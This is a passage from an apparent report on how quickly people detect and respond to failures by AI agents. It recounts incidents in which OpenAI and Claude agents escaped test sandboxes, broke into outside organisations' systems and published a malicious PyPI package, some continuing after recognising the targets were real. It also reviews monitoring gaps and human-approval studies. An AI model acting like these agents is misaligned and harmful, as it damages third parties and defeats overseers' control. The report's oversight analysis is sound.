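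On 16 July, Hugging Face still did not know who was responsible for the attack or which model was behind it. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a worried customer asking whether its own data was affected. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how the two investigations converged on 20 July, when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel stolen credentials that OpenAI had found. Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the intruder had used them.

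Hugging Face therefore learned the source of the attack from OpenAI, a week after ending it. In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is accurate for the alert of 19 July, but *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's staff saw the first signs of an escape only on the weekend after Hugging Face's announcement. By the time of the decisive alert, Hugging Face had been free of the agents for almost six days.

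### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's statement prompted Anthropic to check its own records, and *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports the results. Anthropic began the review on Thursday 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By Friday it had identified three incidents among 141,006 runs. In each, a Claude model had entered the real systems of an outside organisation while trying to find a hidden piece of text in a fictional company's network. The instructions stated that the agent had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

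The earliest of these events happened in April and went unnoticed for 12 to 16 weeks. In August the company found a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into other organisations' systems. That incident went unnoticed for six to eight months, depending on the exact dates, which Anthropic has not given.

The runs were much shorter, at roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work each, according to a later assessment by Anthropic. Someone reading the transcripts the morning after each run could have found the April and January cases within a day or two. Only live monitoring could have stopped the agents during the runs, and it would have had hours to do so, more time than the refund agent's operator had.

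In one incident, however, most of the harm to outsiders happened in a single hour. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install code. The package ran on 15 real systems before PyPI's automatic security checks removed it after about an hour. If the installations were evenly spread, a supervisor who had the package removed after 20 minutes would still have been too late for five of them. One of the 15 systems belonged to a security company, and the agent used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems.

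Anthropic told the three organisations on Monday 27 July, three days after identifying the incidents. Those days can fairly count as notification latency, since only the victims could change their passwords and check what else the agent had touched. Anthropic reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything, so an operator cannot count on the victims of an agent's mistake to report it. Hugging Face had noticed within 58 hours, but it faced thousands of actions over several days, and it has a security team with its own detection software.

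Under this report's definition of detection latency, an agent can detect its own failure, and some did in these cases. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked one company in four separate runs. Its written reasoning shows that it eventually recognised the system as real in all four, but it carried on. An internal research model reached the same conclusion about its own target and stopped. No one at Anthropic looked into either case until July. In the January incident, according to Anthropic, the model attacked real systems after it had tried to abort its task and found that it could not. In such cases, months passed before people were notified of a failure that the agent had detected within hours.

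Anthropic at first accepted that the models believed they were in a simulation, but it is now more cautious and thinks their reasoning was biased towards that conclusion. A monitor does not have to settle what the models believed. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet was real, and that this was "NOT okay", so the statement was in the log before the harm occurred.

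### Why the first search missed a case

Anthropic's first search was fast but missed the January incident. The company wanted to publish quickly and had many transcripts, so it used an AI agent to search runs where it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The search left out a set of transcripts from runs that turned out to have had internet access too. Staff came across them only in August, while assembling material for METR's independent investigation.

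The weak point of the search was probably the choice of where to look. Nobody at Anthropic or at Irregular, the partner that built the tests, had known the machines were online. A search that depends on the company's beliefs about which runs were connected can repeat the mistake that caused the incidents.

The second search depended much less on those beliefs. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as before, including training runs, tests unrelated to cybersecurity, and the logs of agents that worked under other agents. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2 percent, for traces of internet access such as public network addresses, and Claude then reviewed each one. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

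This is reassuring, but weaker evidence than one might expect from so many transcripts. The searchers already knew about the four incidents, so finding them again mainly shows that the method works on cases of that kind. A failure that left no address in the transcript would not have reached the second pass. That pass also relied on a language model's judgement, and Anthropic found that one of its newer monitors treated Mythos 5's claim to be in a simulation as true. The searchers were looking for internet access, so they would not have found an agent that quietly corrupted internal data.

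Delay made this work much harder. A reviewer who checks a run the next day knows which run to read, but Anthropic had to reconstruct months of activity across hundreds of millions of records, which was possible only because it had kept them. An operator that deletes its logs after 90 days would have had no January transcripts to search.

### Silent failures in one assistant

Victims of a break-in may eventually complain, but ordinary errors attract less attention, and there are few measurements of how long they last. The most detailed come from *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026), a study of a single personal-assistant system that Wu owns and operates. The system has run since March 2026. It carries out about 40 scheduled jobs, such as writing an evening digest, and sends Wu the results by chat message.

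Wu collected every incident between 9 April and 2 June that reached live use, continued for a time while all the automatic indicators looked healthy, and ended with a full written analysis. There were 22. Before repairing anything, Wu and an AI assistant had to reconstruct the timeline, to the minute where the logs allowed it. They also had to identify what had set off the failure, what had spread it and what had hidden it. (They adopted this procedure after the second incident and went back to apply it to the first two.)

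Wu reports that the failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. That range is not quite complete, since Wu also describes a nine-hour outage and 67 automatic checks that did nothing for months while reporting success. In the 13-hour case, the agent wrote a harmless-looking note into a file that had a special function, and every later reply to the owner arrived empty. Another component ran without its filter for five days. It had logged the change, but nobody read the entry. The program that was supposed to watch for failures was down for a week because nothing was monitoring it.

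People found about 70 percent of the failures by reading the system's output and noticing something odd, such as a shallow digest or a missing message. The system had 4,286 automatic tests and 827 further checks, which kept passing during most of the incidents. The study leaves out failures that the tests caught early, since those never became silent, so it doesn't show that the tests were useless. It suggests that once a failure has got past the automatic checks, running them again is a poor way to find it. Wu now spends half an hour a week reading the output as an ordinary user would, and reports that this still finds more than the automatic checks do.

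People can also miss a failure when they read an agent's output, because a language model can turn an error into a believable story. In one incident, error messages ended up among the notes a model was supposed to summarise. The model wrote a confident analysis of a crisis at Hugging Face, months before a real one occurred, and the system delivered it as a routine digest. A reader who did not follow the news would have had no reason to doubt it.

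In another failure, the alert lacked the information the owner needed to act on it. For two days, the owner received a generic error message instead of the evening digest. The cause was an exhausted usage allowance, but each program that passed the error along had removed some of the explanation.

Wu estimates that detection took 10 to 100 times as long as repair. At that ratio, a failure that takes an hour to fix has gone unnoticed for between ten hours and about four days. If this holds more widely, an operator who wants to shorten the total delay should usually focus on faster detection. The estimate is rough, however, and the longest case fits it badly. Wu counts 60 days of silence for a backup that kept failing, but also calls the episode a 60-day investigation. The operators spent weeks testing and rejecting six explanations, so they knew for much of that time that something was wrong.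 By the definitions used here, a good part of the 60 days was response time.

All of this comes from one system on one computer with one owner, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. Wu acknowledges that the 70 percent may reflect an unusually attentive owner. A company whose agents write reports that nobody opens would find far fewer failures that way. Wu and the AI assistant classified the incidents themselves, with no independent check. The system had been running for only about three months when the study ended, so the study could not have found a failure that stays hidden for a year.

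### Observed delays

The table compares the measured cases. Where the companies have not published a time, the cell gives the range that the known dates allow.

| Case | Detection latency | Notification latency | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, message board and internet access in May | About two weeks for the message board, close to zero for the internet access | At least 41 days to reach the leaders of incident response | No stop followed |
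| OpenAI, administrator rights on 26 June | 4 to 28 hours | Not published | 8 to 9 days, until staff took the server offline |
| OpenAI, internet access on 8 July | 11.5 days | Part of the next figure | 5 hours 34 minutes from alert to first stops |
| Hugging Face, first exposure on 11 July | Probably more than 40 hours | Not published | Total delay just under 58 hours |
| Anthropic, earliest of the first three incidents | 12 to 16 weeks | 3 days to tell the victims | The runs had already ended |
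| Anthropic, January incident | 6 to 8 months | Not published | The run had already ended |
| PyPI, malicious package | Part of the next figure | None needed | About 1 hour in total, by automatic removal |
| Wu's assistant, 22 incidents | 13 hours to 60 days, including some investigation | Not measured separately | Roughly a tenth to a hundredth of the detection latency |

For Anthropic's cases, the detection figures measure the time until a person found the incident. If the agents' own recognition of an incident counts as detection, some of those months count as notification time instead.

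These figures can't be taken as typical. Short delays are underrepresented because failures that people catch within minutes rarely lead to a public report. The more serious gap is among long delays, because the table can't include failures that nobody has found. A table compiled at the end of July 2026 would have left out Anthropic's January incident, which became the longest delay a few weeks later. Some undiscovered failures may have left no log that would reveal them.

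## How reliably and how fast a supervising person responds

When an alert about OpenAI's agents came in on 27 June, the responders worked out much of what was happening and still let the run continue. Oversight therefore takes more than getting a warning to a person. Supervisors can lengthen the total delay by missing a failure while watching, which adds to detection latency, or by taking too long to understand a warning, which adds to response time. Psychologists have studied both problems since the 1940s, mostly with radar operators, pilots and drivers. Since 2025, several groups have also run experiments on people supervising AI agents.

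### Watching for something rare

During the Second World War, British aircrews on long flights over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for the faint blips of German submarines. *Workload Transition*, a volume from the US National Academies, reports that they missed more blips as the watch went on, even though they were well trained and had every reason to care.

The Royal Air Force asked for a study of the problem, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth built a laboratory version of the task. In his clock test (1948), a pointer moved round a dial in single steps and occasionally made a double step, which participants had to report. As time passed, they noticed fewer double steps and took longer to report the ones they noticed. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. Shorter shifts, breaks and feedback all helped, and amphetamines helped for a while.

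Anyone paying attention could see a double step, so lack of skill doesn't explain the misses. Someone watching an agent's log for a whole shift has a harder task, because a wrong action seldom looks different from a right one. They also get little of the feedback that helped Mackworth's participants, and at Anthropic that feedback took months to arrive.

### Automation complacency

Mackworth's participants only had to watch, but most people who supervise an agent also have other work, and that matters a great deal. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) put 40 people through four half-hour sessions in a simple flight simulator. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for system malfunctions, and they had to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed.

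The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than those whose routine varied. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently whether or not the reliability varied.

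So the participants could do the monitoring, but they stopped paying enough attention once the routine became predictable and other tasks competed for their time. Twenty minutes is early in an agent's run. An overseer who answers email while an agent works through an afternoon or overnight is in the same position as the participants who did worst.

Parasuraman and the psychologist Dietrich Manzey (2010) concluded in a review that complacency appears when several tasks compete for a person's attention, that experts show it as well as beginners, and that simple practice does not remove it. This makes sense if complacency reflects where people direct their attention. People who practise with a system that nearly always works mostly learn that it is safe to look elsewhere.

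Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem in "Ironies of Automation" (1983). Automation takes over the routine work that kept people's skills fresh and leaves them to deal with the rare failures. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies this to AI agents, arguing that as a system gets better, its human supervisor becomes less able to step in reliably and is least prepared for the rare cases that matter most. The retailer's engineer may be fast this year because she used to correct the addresses herself, which her successor may never have done.

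### Taking back the wheel

Some partly automated cars drive themselves until they meet something they can't handle, then signal the driver to take over. Drivers in simulators usually have their hands back on the wheel within a few seconds. In a meta-analysis of such experiments, Zhang and colleagues (2019) found that drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent and more slowly when they had been holding a phone or similar device. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) found that when there was no emergency, some drivers took many times as long as others, and advised designers to plan for the full range of drivers, not just the average one.

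A driver with hands on the wheel has control of the car but may not know what is in the next lane. Someone who grabs the wheel and swerves without looking still has a short take-over time. For a person supervising an agent, acknowledging an alert or opening the log is like putting hands on the wheel. A company that measures response time up to that moment will record a fast response while the engineer is still trying to find out what happened.

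A fast reaction helps little when the warning comes too late, as a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, showed in March 2018. An Uber self-driving test car hit Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road at night. A human operator sat behind the wheel to intervene if the software failed.

The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg several seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her, and each time it discarded the record of her movement that it needed to predict her path. When it finally determined that a collision was imminent, it briefly delayed braking. Uber had built in this delay because of false alarms and relied on the operator to step in. But the car gave no alert when the delay began, and it sounded a warning only an instant before the impact, too late for the operator to prevent it.

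The operator had been looking down at her phone for much of the drive. She looked up just before the crash, took hold of the wheel and braked only after the impact. Such inattention is what one would expect from the complacency research on a route that the car had driven many times. Uber's design depended on her watching at that moment, but did not give her the one piece of information that might have made her look up earlier.

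An earlier warning would have had a drawback, because an operator soon ignores alarms if the car sounds one for every object it can't identify. Still, the car had evidence of danger for several seconds and left the operator almost none of that time to respond. Similarly, some of Anthropic's agents recognised that their targets were real, but no warning reached a person.

### What carries over to agents

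A driver who can see the road needs a few seconds to respond. Someone called to a misbehaving agent has to reconstruct from a log what the agent did, why, and what it has changed elsewhere, so they need at least as long as the driver and probably much longer.

Many agents can stop at almost any point without making things worse, whereas stopping a car in a fast lane is dangerous. An overseer can therefore often stop the agent first and diagnose the problem later, which would have helped Knight Capital. This works only if the on-call engineer has permission to stop an agent on suspicion and won't get into trouble when the suspicion is wrong.

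Recent experiments give some idea of how well people supervise agents, but the settings are usually artificial. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes most empirical work on overseeing AI for relying on controlled studies with contrived checking tasks. Participants should be more alert than they would be at work, because they know they are being studied and errors are far more common than in normal use, but they also have nothing at stake. The percentages below are therefore better for comparing designs than for predicting what a particular company's staff will catch.

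### Approving actions one at a time

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were needed for the user's tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

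One group of 34 people had to approve or refuse every action. They let through 40 percent of the actions that went too far and spent 142 seconds in total, or about eight seconds per decision. The refund agent described earlier acts every four seconds, so a person approving its actions at this pace would take twice as long as the agent and still miss many that went too far.

A second group saw only the ten actions that an AI reviewer passed on, which included all seven bad ones. With fewer interruptions, they spent longer on each action, about 12 seconds, but still approved 46 percent of the bad ones. The difference between this rate and the first group's could easily be chance.

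A third group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. For each rule, they could tell the assistant to go ahead, to ask first, or never to do it, and they chose "ask" for 81 percent of the rules. When the assistant asked, they approved two thirds of the bad actions they saw. An "ask" rule postpones the decision until the person is busy with something else. Yan recruited some of this group later, without random assignment, which weakens the comparison with the other groups.

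Some of these approvals may not have been lapses, since a person may reasonably like an action that the task didn't call for. Most people were happy for the assistant to phone the airport and confirm the flight, which nobody had asked for, while only 21 percent of the first group let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Approval is therefore a weak safeguard against an agent that oversteps in ways that look helpful.

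Sometimes a request looks harmless even though the problem occurred several steps earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are permitted, and the request doesn't show where the file's contents came from.

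In one study, 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, in a test of four kinds of approval screen. The plainest screen described only the action. Another added the user's original instructions and a full log in time order. The most elaborate used the same facts but gave the combined consequence in a single statement, with links to the evidence.

| Approval screen | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
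|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action added | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Instructions and full log added | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| Same facts, consequence stated | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

People who got more information made better decisions but took about twice as long. It is uncertain whether stating the consequence helped beyond the log, because the difference between the last two screens could be chance. When violations ran through several intermediate steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each of these screens. Even in the best result, people approved about one unsafe request in four, and half of the requests they saw were unsafe. At work, an approver might see one unsafe request in a thousand, and Mackworth's results suggest that this rarity would not make them better at catching it.

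### Reviewing finished work

A person who returns to an agent after it has finished, or is called to it halfway through, has to read what it has done. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) measured how long this takes with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system in which an agent browses the web on the user's behalf. Twelve employees of a large technology company each looked at eight completed tasks and decided whether the agent's answer was right. Half of the answers were wrong.

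With the ordinary display, people took just under four minutes per task and judged 73 percent of the answers correctly. Guessing would have given 50 percent. A redesigned display listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and linked each to the evidence. It saved about 12 seconds and raised accuracy to 77 percent, a difference of two answers out of 48.

The redesign also raised average confidence among people who accepted a wrong answer, from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. A supervisor who is confident in a wrong judgment is less likely to ask a colleague before closing the alert. Before adopting a clearer dashboard, an operator should check whether it helps staff find more failures or only makes them more confident in their decisions.

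In an earlier part of the same research, the agent had to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. In six of the twelve completed attempts, it could not find the price for a child and estimated it, and only three of the users noticed. In a second study, people who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's overall procedure had looked reasonable. The same reasoning would have led them to approve of the retailer's agent, which followed a sensible procedure but applied it one line off.

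Four minutes is also a low estimate for a long agent run, because the tasks were short web searches and a timer turned red after five minutes. Nobody had to find out which of several thousand actions had gone wrong, or what had happened in other systems since then.

### Defects that pass the tests

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied errors that give no outward sign. They asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was right, in two it failed the automatic tests, and in two it had a defect that the tests did not catch. They warned participants in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions.

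People readily spotted the failures that the tests exposed, but they found and fixed only 28 (39 percent) of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five.

Laziness explains little of this, because in 65 of the 71 cases people did some checking beyond the compulsory tests. Many of the checks could not have revealed the defect. In one task, the agent's code for adding up a customer's charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance would not be zero.

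Dissanayake and colleagues traced where the 71 attempts broke down. In 40 of them, people tested something relevant to the task, and in 35 they produced evidence that exposed the defect. In five of those 35, they looked at the evidence but did not see what it meant. They recognised the defect in the other 30 and repaired it in 26 of those. Two more repairs came about in other ways. Training reviewers to "check more carefully" would probably address the wrong step, since most of the failures came from not knowing what to test.

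Spending more time may have helped. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, though part of the extra time went on the repair itself. Skill also seemed to help. Beginners resolved 17 percent of the defects and advanced programmers 57 percent, although those groups had only six and seven people, respectively. Previous experience with AI agents made no difference.

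The experiment also showed a small effect resembling complacency. People resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so it may not hold up. If it does, a single success is enough to undo much of the alertness that a failure creates, and an engineer who was careful after last month's incident may no longer be careful.

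### Responding to a warning

Alerts are meant to tell people when to look, but in one study most people who received them still noticed nothing unusual. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 participants did realistic office tasks with agents that an attacker had tampered with, and were then asked whether they had noticed anything unusual. Of those who had seen only a general notice at the start, 8.6 percent said they had. The share rose to 20 percent with a small reminder beside each of the agent's replies, and to 25 percent with an alert that interrupted the work whenever the output was suspicious and that people had to acknowledge before continuing.

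Interrupting people roughly tripled the share who noticed, but three quarters of those interrupted still reported nothing odd, even though they had all clicked to acknowledge the warning. An acknowledgement shows that a warning arrived, but it is poor evidence that the person understood it. An on-call system that stops escalating as soon as someone presses "acknowledge" may therefore leave the problem with a person who thinks it is nothing.

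The participants were mostly well educated and used AI often, and about three quarters had said beforehand that they were confident they would spot problems. Technical specialists did slightly worse than the others. This seems to conflict with the programming experiment, where skill helped, but the tasks differed. Knowing how to test code helps when someone sets out to test it, but does little if they don't suspect that anything needs testing.

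People can sometimes prevent harm without understanding it. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), 22 people dealt with websites containing manipulative designs, such as a pre-ticked box that shares personal data. They did half of the 16 tasks alone and in the other half watched a recording of an OpenAI agent, which they could reject. They avoided the manipulation more often as overseers in ten tasks, equally often in four and less often in two. But they noticed fewer of the manipulative designs as overseers, because they looked mainly at what the agent was doing.

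They did better partly because they stopped the agent at the first unexpected move, for instance when it accepted terms and conditions without scrolling through them. The agent also avoided several of the designs by itself. This supports letting people stop an agent on suspicion and diagnose the problem later, since people are quite good at noticing when an agent departs from what they expected. Stopping on suspicion won't help with a failure that looks like normal work.

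### Checking along the way

People who struggle to review a long run can review it in parts. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) worked out how often a user should check an agent to finish the task in the least time. They had watched people deal with errors in four stages: confirming whether the result looks right, going back through the steps to find the first mistake, telling the agent how to correct it, and waiting while it redoes the work.

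Their model gives each step a probability of success and each stage a duration in seconds. For every possible next check, it adds the time the check takes to the expected time for finding and redoing mistakes, weighted by where the first mistake is likely to be. It then works backwards from the end of the task to find the schedule of checks with the shortest expected total time. Suppose an agent makes a mistake at step 2 of a 16-step task and each step takes ten seconds. A user who checks only at the end waits 150 seconds while the agent redoes 15 steps. If the user checks after step 4, the agent redoes three steps in 30 seconds.

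In a test with 48 people and simulated agents, the schedule cut the average time per task from 265 to 229 seconds. It saved about 29 percent when the error came early and almost nothing when it came in the middle, but tasks took slightly longer when the error came late. Each check also took 38 percent less time because people had fewer steps to think about. In tasks of 8 to 16 steps, people spent an average of 32 seconds per task confirming and 22 seconds finding the mistake.

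These agents got each step right 87.5 to 93 percent of the time, which works out to success on only about a third of whole tasks. With failures that common, frequent checks are clearly worthwhile. The best agents now fail much less often on short tasks like these, and as the failure rate falls, fewer checks are worthwhile under the same model.

### When it makes sense not to look

One objection to the idea of complacency is that a person who stops checking an agent that almost never fails may be using their time well. The people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment described their own checking in those terms. They checked important work, let unimportant work through, and saw less reason to look once an agent had done well for a while.

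A simple calculation shows how far the objection goes. Let q be the chance that a run has failed, d the chance that a reviewer who looks will catch the failure in time, L the loss this would prevent and c the cost of looking. A check is worth making if:

q × d × L > c

Suppose a review takes four minutes of a person's time at $60 an hour, so each review costs $4, and the reviewer catches 40 percent of failures. If one run in 20 fails, reviewing is worth the money when a failure would cost more than $200. If one run in 1,000 fails, a failure would have to cost more than $10,000. Reviewing 1,000 runs at that lower failure rate would take about 67 working hours and catch an average of 0.4 failures. Skipping the review is a sound decision for an agent that drafts social media posts.

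The objection fails in two kinds of case. In the first, L is very large. A deleted customer database or a break-in at another company can justify the review even if only one run in 1,000 fails, but the reviewer sees 999 uneventful runs for each failure and will be tempted to stop. The reviewer bears c every day in time and boredom, while the company or its customers bear most of L, so stopping can be reasonable for the reviewer even when it leaves everyone else worse off.

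In the second case, the reviewer has the wrong value for q. People judge how often an agent fails from the failures they notice. If they miss 60 percent of silent defects but still feel confident, as in the programming experiment, an agent that fails in five of 100 runs will seem to fail in two. They will then check less and notice even fewer failures. The estimate has to come from another source, such as a thorough audit of a random sample of runs.

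Urging reviewers to pay closer attention wouldn't help much in either case, because they are responding sensibly to the job as they experience it. If a safety plan depends on someone watching an agent that rarely fails, the operator should expect that person's attention to lapse and should not count the watching as a means of detection. Software is better suited to continuous monitoring because it doesn't get bored, and people can be called in when there is something to decide.

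The operator then has to allow for a slow and fallible response. The refund agent's 20-minute deadline left ten minutes for the human response, which is plenty of time if the engineer may stop the agent first and investigate later, but looks short if the engineer must diagnose the fault before acting. People spent almost 11 minutes on a silent defect in a single function they had just watched an agent write. If engineers acknowledge one warning in four without really responding, a quarter of the failures will overrun the deadline however fast the average engineer is.

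## How closely people watch agents at work

At work, people decide for themselves how closely to watch an agent, whereas participants in an experiment watch because a researcher has asked them to. The best evidence of how closely people watch at work is in the usage logs of the companies that sell agents, and most of these logs come from programming.

### How long agents work between instructions

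Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy drew on two sources. The first is a sample of single actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models, which the study used to estimate irreversible tool calls. The sample covers many kinds of work but doesn't show how the actions fit together. The second is a set of logs from interactive sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The logs show whole sessions but cover only one product.

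The study divides each session into turns, which this report calls runs. A turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when the agent finishes or has a question, or when the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and the median had stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months.

The longest turns grew, however. Anthropic found that the length exceeded by only one turn in 1,000 rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell slightly, perhaps because the number of users doubled by mid-February and people returned from holiday projects to narrower work tasks. The rise was steady, with no jumps when new models came out, which suggests that users were also becoming more willing to leave the agent alone.

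*Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13.5 million sessions of the programming agent GitHub Copilot from the first week of June 2026. The median turn took 63 seconds, and nine in ten ended within about six and a half minutes. A user who checks the result after every turn will therefore usually have a chance to notice a failure within minutes.

The average turn in the same data took 396 seconds, which is longer than nine turns in ten. The longest tenth of turns must fill at least two thirds of agents' working time, because the published percentiles allow the other nine tenths to contribute at most 131 seconds to that average. Agents spend some of this time only waiting for slow or stalled commands. An operator who estimates the risk from the median turn will overlook the long turns, in which a failure has the most time to grow.

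People also divide their attention among several agents. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied how people use OpenAI's agent Codex. In one week of June, about a third of users outside OpenAI had at least two agents working at once, and 29 percent of OpenAI's own staff had five or more at some point. The median employee's agents worked for a total of 2.5 hours a day, but at the 99th percentile the figure was about 71 hours. If an employee at that level spent ten hours a day watching agents, each hour of agent work would get about eight minutes of attention. OpenAI's staff have no usage limits and know the tools unusually well, so few other workplaces will use agents this heavily yet.

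### More automatic approval and more interruptions

At the time of Anthropic's February study, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the setting. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. Users also interrupted the agent more often as they gained experience, from about 5 percent of turns to about 9 percent.

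Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise. Newcomers approve every step, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If that is right, experienced users may be supervising as well as before, with less wasted effort.

But the same figures could mean that experienced users check less. Someone who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing one. Once the agent stops asking for approval, the user has to interrupt it, so interruptions can rise even as users pay less attention. Experienced users may also hand over longer tasks, which give them more time to interrupt.

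That effect could be large enough to reverse the trend, though its size is uncertain. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that an instruction typically led to five actions when it came from a novice at the task and twelve when it came from an expert. Expertise in a task is different from experience with the product, but if the two went together, interruptions would have fallen from one per 100 actions to one per 133.

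Heavy users may also have been more trusting from the start. The approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study came out had averaged about five a day.

Following the same people over time would show whether their habits change, and counting interruptions per hour of agent work would remove the effect of longer turns. The most useful data would come from runs known to have failed. If experienced users stop a larger share of those runs than new users do, and stop them sooner after the first wrong action, their supervision is better targeted. Stopping a smaller share would mean they are checking too little, however often they interrupt.

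Figures from Anthropic's own staff are compatible with both explanations. Between August and December 2025, their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, so people evidently step in less as an agent improves.

### Who stops the agent

Claude Code also stops by itself to ask questions. On complex tasks it did this more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic had a Claude model sort the reasons for 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns, and these were the most common:

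| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for passwords or access | 12% | The user wanted to take the next step | 7% |
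| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Users supplied missing context or corrected the agent in only about a third of interruptions. If that share holds for experienced users, they interrupt for these reasons in about 3 percent of their turns.

An agent's questions bring the user back to the work and let them look it over. But most of these questions are about what the user wants, and reporting a mistake is not a common reason for asking. An agent that hasn't detected that it is one row off in a customer database won't ask about the error. Training can make agents better at recognising when to ask, but someone also has to see the question, and an agent that stops at midnight may wait until morning for an answer.

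### What approval rates show

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of the agent's permission requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start with these requests switched off. Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported an approval rate of 93 percent and warned of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

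If the two figures are comparable, refusals fell by more than half. Meanwhile, a growing share of users had written rules that let routine commands run without a request. That should have made the remaining requests riskier on average and, if anything, increased refusals. Agents may have become better at proposing sensible actions, or users may have become quicker to approve them.

The approval rate can't show whether users catch dangerous requests, because such requests are probably rare. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 requests are dangerous, and users refuse 3,000 requests in total. If they refused all 100 dangerous requests and 2,900 harmless ones, the approval rate would be 97 percent. If they approved all 100 dangerous requests and still refused the 2,900 harmless ones, it would be 97.1 percent.

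Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a programming study and replaced the text of one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests, consistent with research on complacency. These figures may understate how well people do when they have something to lose, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and Anthropic was making the case for an automatic alternative. Even so, the refusal rate would have to be several times higher before anyone could rely on these approvals.

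Users pay more attention to plans, rejecting 39 percent of those the agent presents for approval. This fits the analysis of 400,000 sessions, in which people made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do and only 20 percent of those about how. The division is efficient, but it leaves the agent to catch execution errors like the retailer's.

Many users are no longer asked to approve each action. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have by default used software that checks each action and blocks risky ones. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the product returns to manual approval. The February figures on approval therefore reflect a default that no longer applies to these users.

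### Agents with a limit on their steps

Outside programming, much of the evidence comes from developers' own accounts. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed people who build agents, collecting data on 86 systems in regular or pilot use. The most common fields were finance, technology and corporate services. Of the 60 respondents who reported how many steps their agent took before a person intervened, 68 percent said at most ten, and 47 percent said fewer than five. In the interviews, developers said they had limited the steps deliberately, partly because the agents' planning was unpredictable.

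A fixed limit on steps makes the agent stop even if everyone has forgotten about it. But an agent can do a lot of harm in ten steps, and the agent at PocketOS deleted the database in a single step. The person who intervenes may also give the next instruction without checking the previous steps.

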